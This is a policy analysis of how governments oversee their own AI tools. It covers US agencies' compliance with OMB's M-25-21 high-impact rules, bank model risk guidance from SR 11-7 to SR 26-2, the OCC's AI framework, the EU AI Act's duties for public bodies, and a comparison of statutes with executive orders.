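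An agency that neither complies nor has a waiver must "safely discontinue" the software. M-25-21 does not name the official who should give that order or set a penalty for an agency that keeps using the software. OMB, backed by the president's authority, can demand documentation through the inventory, periodic reviews or a specific request. People inside the agency make every other decision from inventory entry to shutdown.

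Agencies worked out the details themselves. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined about 20 of the compliance plans due in September 2025. The Department of Energy had set up a working group and a checklist for deciding whether a use was high-impact. The Department of Transportation had a committee to advise its AI officer on AI's effects on rights and safety, and a system that tracked determinations, waivers and plans for reducing risk. For nine of the largest agencies, FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor the AI strategy that M-25-21 also requires.

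### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 215 of the 445. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information on risk, though its data may not include the updates agencies posted around the deadline.

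Reporters then asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table gives the main results from FedScoop's April 2026 article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position shortly after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
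| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with its independent review unfinished and its monitoring still in development |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
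| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk ratings; said it had not had to terminate any use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

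The five departments that published nothing include Justice and Homeland Security, which report more high-impact uses than any agency except the VA, among them a face-matching app that immigration agents use in the field. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since people had known the deadline was coming. Six months earlier, Homeland Security and Transportation had described some of the more elaborate review procedures in their compliance plans. They may have applied the safeguards without publishing anything. But FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that several Justice Department agencies had not finished the required assessments, which they described as in progress.

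The EPA's remaining high-impact use is the clearest departure from the rule. It was deployed but did not meet the requirements, so the agency had to stop using it or waive the unmet requirements. The EPA told FedScoop that it was coordinating across its offices to confirm the status of its AI uses and would take any necessary corrective action. FedScoop reported no shutdown, no waiver and no response from OMB. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* web page shows that the agency posted another version on 4 May, a month after the deadline.

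The inventories let outsiders check officials' statements. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory entry showed that two of those guardrails were unfinished. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a pilot as retired. Reporters could find these discrepancies within days because OMB had made agencies publish their answers in a common format.

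### Safeguards or new labels?

The deadline did make some agencies act. The VA's 90 entries include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, where a missed finding could be fatal, and the agency withdrew four others from use or from the deployed list. Most labels also remained after the change of administration. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those previously marked as rights- or safety-impacting, or 85%, were marked high-impact in 2025. Another eight received the label for the first time.

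The high-impact share of all reported uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. This is weaker evidence of relabelling than it seems, because part of the fall came from NASA. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects, and only one of them was high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The number of high-impact uses rose from 351 to 445.

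Still, some agencies escaped the requirements by reclassifying their AI uses. Brookings counted 32 uses that agencies downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found 110 uses in a new category for AI that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined was not, or about one for every four uses that agencies accepted as high-impact.

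Some of these decisions were probably right. Copilot is a general office assistant, and a laboratory's copy of it seems unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. Energy may have been too cautious the first time, and so may the EPA with its records system. The FBI's tools for triaging threats, which were among the 32, are more worrying. Even if an agent makes every decision about the threats that reach her, the software affects which ones she sees first, and a warning it ranks too low could wait until it is too late to act on.

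The timing of the April changes is one reason to be suspicious of them, and the difference in paperwork is another. An agency with a tool that is hard to bring into compliance will usually find it easier to argue that the rules don't apply than to ask for an exception. Relabelling the tool requires only a written explanation from an official to the AI officer. A waiver requires a risk assessment, the AI officer's personal decision, a report to OMB within 30 days, a public summary and a new certification each year. M-25-21 also requires a public summary of determinations by the same deadline, but OMB's later reporting instructions explain only how to publish waivers.

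This may explain why waivers are so rare. FedScoop found none disclosed in the compliance plans it examined in 2025. In April 2026 it found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department's AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had labelled the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Given the gaps at NASA, the EPA and the State Department, agencies were more likely leaving requirements unmet without recording a waiver than meeting every requirement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

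Critics blame the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover the search engine an official uses to find a form. Agencies would have to write impact assessments for hundreds of harmless tools, and might well do so carelessly. It might be better to keep the definition and restore the 2024 rule on who can apply it, so that the AI officer has to sign each exemption and report it to OMB.

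In August 2026, by contrast, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that some uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### What a completed form can show

The VA completed 90 entries, the best compliance result in the April inquiry, but these entries give little evidence of whether its safeguards work. Seven of the nine fields are multiple choice. An agency reports that it tested a tool but not the results, so a tool that performed badly can have the same entry as one that performed well. The fields also omit error rates, the number of people who appealed and how often they won.

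Human oversight is an even bigger gap. OMB asks whether a tool has an appropriate fail-safe, but not whether a person reviews its output or has time to, so a department could complete all nine fields truthfully even if it could not maintain human review. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

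The public record may even have become less detailed. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA had described its risk management in more detail in 2024, including what it was doing to protect veterans. She said the VA might still be taking the same care and have chosen not to publish the details, but that the omission left her much less confident.

The risk fields also leave out many uses, because agencies complete them only for deployed tools. Brookings found that nearly 60% of uses with a known status were still in pilot or pre-deployment. The VA withdrew four tools, and the inventory would look the same whether the department switched off those it moved back to pre-deployment or staff kept using them under the new status. The deadline protected veterans from tools that were not ready only if the VA switched them off.

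An auditor could find out which of these happened. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has examined some related questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) concluded that OMB's guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks of AI, and recommended that OMB give agencies more direction. A second GAO report with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence*, followed in October and covered the Defense Department, which does not have to publish an inventory. Officials there had counted 378 AI uses by February. GAO recommended that the department's AI office clarify roles in the forum where it resolves problems with responsible AI, and address its shortage of suitable staff.

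Neither report tested whether the minimum practices work in civilian agencies. GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 does include monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring experts to do it, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

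## Do central banks hold their own models to the standard they set for banks?

US model risk guidance does not require the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, to hold its own models to the standard it sets for banks. The guidance covers the models that commercial banks use to approve loans, measure risk and decide how much capital to hold. Its first comprehensive version was a supervision letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The letter was in form an internal instruction, addressed to the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff, but it covered the models of the banks they supervised. GAO, the congressional auditor, also said in its legal opinion *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 concerned what banks should do, not the Federal Reserve's management.

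The letter is still useful here because it sets out a method that banks have used for fifteen years and that a central bank could adopt for its own systems without anyone's permission. Its history also shows how far a regulator can govern through guidance that is not strictly binding.

### The 2011 method

The Federal Reserve wrote the guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Some or all of the inputs can be human judgments, as long as the output is a number. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a loan officer's written opinion of the borrower.

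A model can do harm because it is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong job. A bank might, for example, apply a formula built on data from salaried borrowers to the self-employed. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) therefore calls for developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose. They then document the theory behind the model, show that the data suit it, and test it with extreme values to find out where it stops working.

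Other people then validate the model. They should generally have had no part in building or using it, and no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing, but an independent party must review their work critically. Validators examine the design, monitor the model once it is in use, and compare its estimates with what happened. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should either not use the model or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed. The bank should review every model at least once a year, including those it bought from a supplier.

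Monitoring includes counting overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or change the model's output. A high override rate often means the model needs rebuilding. The same count would help US federal agencies tell whether an AI score is "a principal basis" for an official's decisions.

The guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. The two agencies thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises when a model launches on time has poor incentives. One who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose memos nobody has to answer lacks influence. The agencies suggested judging influence by results, such as a record of models that the bank changed after validation. The independent reviewer in a US federal agency is in a weak position by that measure, because the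 reviewer can comment on an AI tool but cannot stop its launch.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default within a year, so the bank expects 200 defaults. Even a perfect model would usually miss by a few, because defaults depend partly on luck. If each loan defaults independently of the others, the standard deviation (the usual measure of such variation) is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14. In about 95 years out of 100, defaults should fall between 172 and 228.

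At the end of the year, 260 borrowers have defaulted, 60 more than the model predicted. The gap is more than four standard deviations, and luck alone would produce a year this bad less than once in 10,000 years. The validators challenge the model, and the bank has to find out whether the builders left out something important, specified the model wrongly, or were unlucky.

The builders may object that this arithmetic treats loan defaults as independent, when a recession hits many borrowers at once. Suppose the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, or 50 loans. The combined standard deviation is then about 52, and 260 defaults is an ordinary bad year.

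This defence might be correct. If it is, a year with 300 defaults is also quite possible, and the bank may need more capital than it thought. If the builders thought of the argument only after seeing the result, the validators have good reason to distrust it, since any miss can be explained by a wide enough margin of error. This is why the guidance refers to thresholds of acceptable error that the bank has set in advance.

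The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that before the 2008 financial crisis, institutions relied on models that underestimated correlations between losses under extreme stress, and that few people inside those institutions were in a position to object.

### Why free text is harder to test

Suppose the same bank uses a language model to summarise loan files for its credit staff. The summary is not a quantitative estimate, so the tool may not count as a model under the 2011 definition. (A language model does calculate probabilities for the next word, but the credit staff never use them.) In a footnote, the agencies asked banks to put such qualitative tools through "a rigorous control process", but did not describe one.

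A summary also cannot be checked against a later event, the way a loan forecast can be checked against whether the borrower defaults. People have to read a sample and grade it, and a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one lawsuit that matters. For a narrow task, the arithmetic of the loan example still works. If the bank tolerates serious errors in 2% of summaries and its graders find them in 23 of 500, that is 13 more than expected, again a gap of over four standard deviations. But the count depends on what the graders regard as serious, and two of them may disagree about the same summary.

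The results also go out of date quickly. Comparing past forecasts with outcomes is informative because the bank still uses the model that made the forecasts. But a supplier may replace a language model every few months, and the 500 graded summaries are then evidence only about the old model, so an annual review would be far too slow.

Staff also keep finding new uses for a chatbot. Under the 2011 method, a bank should check any extension of a model beyond its original purpose. This is manageable when the model is a formula for predicting loan defaults and an extension means a new type of loan. But someone might extend a chatbot at any time by asking it to draft a letter to a borrower, and a validator who has tested only its summaries knows little about how well it writes letters.

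Some of the method transfers well. Validators can change a borrower's name or the order of the documents and see whether the summary changes, much as they would vary the inputs to a formula. Effective challenge transfers best because it concerns the people doing the checking, whatever they check. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, are harder. The American Banker article points out that one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so errors can spread through a whole process, while SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the 2011 text also told banks to assess interactions among models and to test how one model's results affected others that relied on them. However, it was written with chains of calculations in mind, and agents can also move money.

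### What the agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The new version is known as SR 26-2, after the number of its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The table compares the 2011 text with the new one, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

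| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | "Most relevant" to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones with unusual exposure to model risk |
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods; leaves out mathematical theory, simple spreadsheet arithmetic and basic rule-based software |
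| Validators | Generally people who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Legal force | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | No enforceable standards |

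The new guidance is much shorter. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the cuts, including the detailed treatment of overrides, early warning measures and checks on computer code. The agencies kept effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. However, they dropped the advice on validators' pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers, which had given the idea much of its practical content.

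The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Orrick adds that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. This complaint is reasonable, since a small bank with a few simple models gains little from procedures designed for a trading house. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually.

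The agencies left out generative and agentic AI for a different reason, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI. If a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications, the guidance applies to the network but not to a chatbot that explains the score to a loan officer. For tools like the chatbot, the agencies told banks to use their own risk management practices to determine suitable controls.

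Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the agencies as saying that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance, and argues that banks must face its risks regardless. Speed is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests for language models, but a poor one for withholding general principles such as independent review, which make up most of SR 26-2. The American Banker article makes a better argument for the exclusion, which is that SR 11-7 was built for statistical models and applying it rigidly to language models was slowing down careful projects. The article supports the agencies' decision to remove a framework that did not fit, but warns of the danger in not replacing it.

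*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress for firmer rules on AI, whereas the banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance.

### How guidance gets its force

The Federal Reserve told GAO in 2019 that its supervision letters do not bind institutions. Banks still spent heavily on complying with SR 11-7, as Orrick notes, and reorganised their staff around it. They probably did so because a bank that ignored the letter would have had to explain itself to the examiners who judge its safety and soundness. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest institutions.

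In 2026 the agencies gave up part of this power by writing that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism here means the findings that examiners issue when they want a bank to fix something. The sentence is itself a self-issued internal rule, since it restrains the agencies' own examiners, and a footnote ties it to an appendix in each agency's regulations. The same footnote keeps an exception for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation, but can still act if the omission makes the bank unsafe, which in practice may mean waiting until the damage is visible.

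The sentence is part of a wider retreat in bank supervision. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

According to GAO's opinion on SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve also did not follow a rule that Congress had set for it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. The Federal Reserve never sent SR 11-7. When Senator Thom Tillis asked about this in 2019, GAO concluded that the letter was a "rule" under the act, even though it was not binding, because it set expectations for banks and had a substantial effect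 on their operations. The guidance had by then been in use for eight years, and it stayed in use for almost seven more.

That act exempts rules about an agency's own management or personnel. GAO found that the exemption did not cover SR 11-7 because the letter was about banks. If the Federal Reserve wrote a similar letter about its own models, or about how its economists may use chatbots, the exemption would probably apply, and Congress would not automatically receive notice of the letter.

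### Filling the gap for banks

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their new guidance but promised a request for information on how banks use AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, said the request would come "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request among the bulletins issued between 2 and 11 September. The closest is a request for comment on proposed guidance about third-party risk, which matters to banks that buy AI from suppliers but is separate from the promised request.

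Other supervisors were already acting on AI, but these efforts concerned the banks' systems and not the supervisors' own. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) describes three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, questioning banks about advanced AI. They asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

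On 4 November the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, less than seven months after calling the technology too novel to include. The framework, OCC (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following a recent executive order. It has sixteen components, from permitted uses to internal audit, and the OCC plans to update it regularly.

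The OCC framework's most useful idea is to rank AI systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives them and how closely people oversee them, more than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. For language models, this is a more practical starting point than asking whether their output is quantitative. The framework also borrows from the older method of managing model risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some of the older principles may still be instructive, but that a bank may need to adjust how often it checks its systems and how independent those checks are, because the systems give varying answers and suppliers update them continuously.

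The same law firm stresses that the framework sets no expectations or requirements for banks. Almost all of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Still, a bank that knows an examiner's questions in advance will probably prepare answers to them, which is how SR 11-7 came to matter.

### Turning the method inward

The OCC discloses in a footnote to its framework that it prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. This is a small piece of evidence about how a supervisor handles its own AI. The OCC is not a central bank, but it co-wrote the 2011 standard. Someone applying that standard would also ask whether the reviewer was independent of whoever ran the AI, what she changed, and whether she could have rejected the draft. The footnote doesn't include this information. By the framework's own reasoning, drafting is a fairly low-risk use,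 and the disclosure is more than many institutions offer. But examiners will use the document at national banks across the country, so a mistake in it could affect many of them.

The 2011 method would fit a central bank's numerical models well. An inflation forecast is a number that can be compared with the figure the statistics office later publishes. One complication is that two-year forecasts yield only five separate results in a decade, too few for a convincing test. The 2011 guidance addressed this problem in banks' long-range models by recommending additional tests over shorter periods.

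The other complication is specific to central banks, which act on their forecasts. Suppose a model predicts 4% inflation, the central bank raises interest rates in response, and inflation comes in at 2.5%. The model may have been right about what would have happened without the increase. To test it, validators would have to rerun it with the interest rates the bank set and compare the result with actual inflation. Without this check, the builders could blame rate increases for any forecast that proved too high, just as the loan modellers could blame a recession.

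Effective challenge would be harder for a central bank to reproduce than the statistics. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, warns that people who use a model seldom question a result that suits them. A governor who has publicly favoured lower interest rates has little reason to question a forecast of low inflation, and the validators work for an institution that she helps to run. In a commercial bank, validators in that position are backed by an examiner with separate authority and a different employer. A central bank that copied SR 11-7 into its own manual would have the procedures but not the examiner, who did most to make banks follow them.

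Publication could make up for part of this. If a central bank releases its forecasts, assumptions and past errors, outside economists can run the comparison themselves and publicly criticise the bank when its model fails. They cannot do the same for a language model that summarises confidential bank reports for supervisors, because they see neither the reports nor the summaries. Someone with access would have to check that kind of tool, and SR 26-2 assigns no one to do so. It requires no report on the Federal Reserve's own models and sets no date for reviewing them.

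The revision also lowered the standard that a central bank would be matching. Before April 2026, a central bank that committed to the standard it set for banks would have needed independent validators and a review of its models at least once a year. Today it could make the same commitment and decide on both case by case. For chatbots and agents, it would only have to choose its own controls.

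## What does a statute add when the body it binds is a government?

A central bank that chooses its own controls for chatbots can also drop them. A legislature can prevent that by passing a statute, which a public body cannot repeal alone. It also has powers that the bank lacks. It can give people a right to an explanation and let them enforce it in court. It can place a regulator over a ministry, authorise fines, and set aside money that the ministry may spend only on compliance.

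Internal rules can include some of the features of a statute, such as appeals and outside access to impact assessments, but whoever issued the rules can remove them. In 2025, for example, OMB dropped its notice requirement for adverse decisions without a vote in Congress.

However, legislatures do not always use their powers when they regulate a government. Some statutes on government AI contain little more than instructions to write a memorandum or publish a list.

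### A welfare office under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) goes further than most. It covers public bodies as well as companies, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including tools for policing, border control, hiring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It also lists tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them, much like item AR4 in the Brazilian resolution.

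A city welfare office that wants to use software to score applications for housing benefit must first assess how the software would affect fundamental rights. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces this duty from the EU AI Act, which applies it to bodies governed by public law and to private firms providing public services. The office must describe how it will use the software, who could be harmed and how, which staff will oversee it, and what the office will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

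A US agency also writes an impact assessment, but its reviewer and the official who accepts the risk both work for the agency. The European office has to show its assessment to an outside regulator. It can go ahead without the regulator's approval, though, so a poor assessment delays nothing unless the regulator reads it and acts.

The welfare office must also register its use of the software in an EU database, and it may not use a high-risk system that the supplier has failed to register. It must tell applicants that the software helps decide their claims. Rejected applicants can demand an explanation of the software's role in the decision, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the regulator. The statute thus requires the kind of notice that OMB dropped from its own rules.

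The public register has a large gap because police, immigration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a section that regulators can see but the public cannot. Journalists therefore cannot compare an official's statement with the entry, the way they did with NASA and the State Department in April 2026.

The Act also has a classification problem, since a supplier may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment that a person will make. The CNJ's annex contains almost the same exception. The European version does not cover systems that profile people, and a supplier that relies on it must still document its reasoning and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reduced the information that registration entries must contain, but national authorities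 can still ask for the supplier's full assessment. The statute therefore lets someone outside the office check where the supplier drew the line between helping with a decision and making one, although it does not make that line any easier to draw.

### Fining a public body

A company that uses a prohibited form of AI in the EU can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a government may exempt its ministries altogether. The regulator could still order an exempt ministry to stop using a system.

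The Act leaves no such choice for the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent body that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for most other breaches. These sums are small for an institution the size of the European Commission, and the fines go into the EU's general budget, which also pays for the institutions. A published finding that the Commission had broken a law it proposed would probably do it more harm than the fine.

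The Supervisor's independence matters more than the size of the fines. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole authority over many systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. If those powers had covered EU institutions, the Commission would have been policing itself. The EU kept the institutions' systems under the Supervisor and exempted systems for the administration of justice from the AI Office's sole authority.

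Courts are harder for any outside regulator to oversee. The Act forbids market surveillance authorities to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could examine a court's drafting tool and the supplier's test results, but it would have to be careful about asking why a judge accepted a particular draft. Litigants often want to know this, and would normally have to raise it on appeal.

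The Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. OMB's M-25-21 has a similar exclusion for national security systems. Parliament and Council could have gone further here than an internal rule does, but chose not to. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, because if a ministry also uses an intelligence tool to screen benefit claims, the Act covers that use.

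### Dates that moved

Most of these duties are still untested because the European Union postponed the high-risk rules a few days before they were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* give the current position.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as benefit decisions | From 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
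| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| AI in the EU's large security and migration databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and two more are due in December 2026. The Supervisor has been able to impose fines since August 2025, so it could fine an EU institution that used a banned system today, but the welfare office would not yet need a rights assessment.

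The transitional rules are in one respect stricter for governments than for companies. A private employer can keep using an old recruitment tool indefinitely if nobody significantly changes its design, but the supplier and user of a system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption for older systems is still generous, because it covers every unit of a type and model that first reached the market before the cutoff date. A city could buy its copy in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply.

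The reasons for the delay bear on whether a statute can bind governments. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the European Union blames late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities". Member states were responsible for setting up those authorities, which would supervise their own ministries, among others. Some states were late, and the ministries then received another sixteen months. No ministry could have postponed the rules alone, but national governments helped to do so through their votes in the Council, which passed the postponement together with the European Parliament.

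The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Employers, including public ones, previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures that support it, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level.

### American statutes and the Brazilian bill

The US Congress has passed much lighter statutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI and reduce discriminatory effects, and required agencies to publish plans for following it. The Act also required OPM, the government's personnel office, to create an official job category for AI specialists, and set up a centre of expertise in the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies. The Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence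 bill, made the use-case inventory a statutory duty, where previously a presidential order had required it.

Neither act gives a veteran or a benefits claimant a right to challenge a decision, and neither creates a regulator outside the executive branch. The acts require OMB's guidance and the inventories to exist, but leave most of the content to OMB. So OMB could drop several safeguards in 2025 and still obey the statute by issuing the memorandum Congress had required.

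Brazil's bill 2338/2023 is closer to the European model. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it. The Senate's text classifies AI that helps judges investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk where it endangers individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law, but excludes tools for purely administrative work. It would let people affected by a high-risk system ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it.

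A Brazilian litigant would hold these rights under a statute that the CNJ could not amend. But they would be of little use to her unless someone also made courts disclose or record their use of AI. Under the Senate's text, the national data protection authority would coordinate enforcement. If that authority, which is outside the judiciary, tried to inspect a judge's drafting tools, it would soon meet the same concern about judicial independence as its European counterparts.

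### Did the statute do better than the orders?

The United States allows an unusually direct comparison between a statute and internal rules, because the same agencies had to follow both at about the same time. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined two executive orders and the AI in Government Act. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 dealt mainly with research, standards and regulation, and the Trustworthy AI Order of 2020 with the government's own use of AI. All three bind federal agencies, but a president can revoke the orders and not the Act.

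The researchers read the documents line by line and extracted every instruction that a federal body "shall" do something, finding 45 duties. They sorted these into duties with a deadline, duties without one, and continuing duties with no specific product. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that someone had carried out each duty. Where a duty was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

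Public information showed that agencies had carried out 27% of the duties and had failed to carry out 16% by the deadline. The remaining 58% could not be classified from that information. The table shows the number of duties these percentages imply for each instrument.

| Instrument | Duties | Carried out | Not carried out | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
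| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

(The published version of this table seems to have the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round, since they contradict the accompanying text. The text also counts 11 completed duties, but 27% of 45 is 12.)

The statute did worse than either order. Agencies clearly carried out only one of its duties, setting up the centre of expertise. They missed all four of its deadlines: May 2021 for OPM's plan for the new job category, October 2021 for OMB's memorandum, April 2022 for the agencies' own plans, and July 2022 for the job category itself and an estimate of how many AI staff each agency needed. OMB's memorandum, M-24-10, did not appear until March 2024, more than two years late.

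Six duties are too few to prove that statutes work less well than orders. The four failures were also connected. Agencies could hardly publish plans for following a memorandum that did not exist, so two offices, OMB and OPM, account for much of the poor result. It is also easier to show that someone has missed a dated duty than a vague one, which makes a carefully drafted law look worse than a vague one. But Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies had met dated duties in the executive orders at a higher rate, though often late. The Act's higher rank was at least not enough to get its deadlines met, even though OPM owed its first plan to Congress, which could see that nothing had arrived.

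The executive orders were not very successful either. Under the Trustworthy AI Order, agencies had to publish inventories of their AI uses by March 2022. The researchers found none for 168 of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies they checked. Some of these may have had no AI to report, so the researchers looked separately at 49 bodies that an earlier study had found using or testing it. Of those, 23 had published no inventory. Customs and Border Protection left its face recognition system for travellers out of the inventory, even though it had a public website about the system.

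Eight agencies published an inventory, or an explanation for not having one, after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. Congress made inventories a statutory duty that same month, so it is hard to tell whether the agencies were responding to the new law, the bad publicity or pressure from the White House. Lawrence and colleagues noticed that OMB has extra authority over the finances of nearly all the agencies they knew had published late, which suggests that White House pressure played a part.

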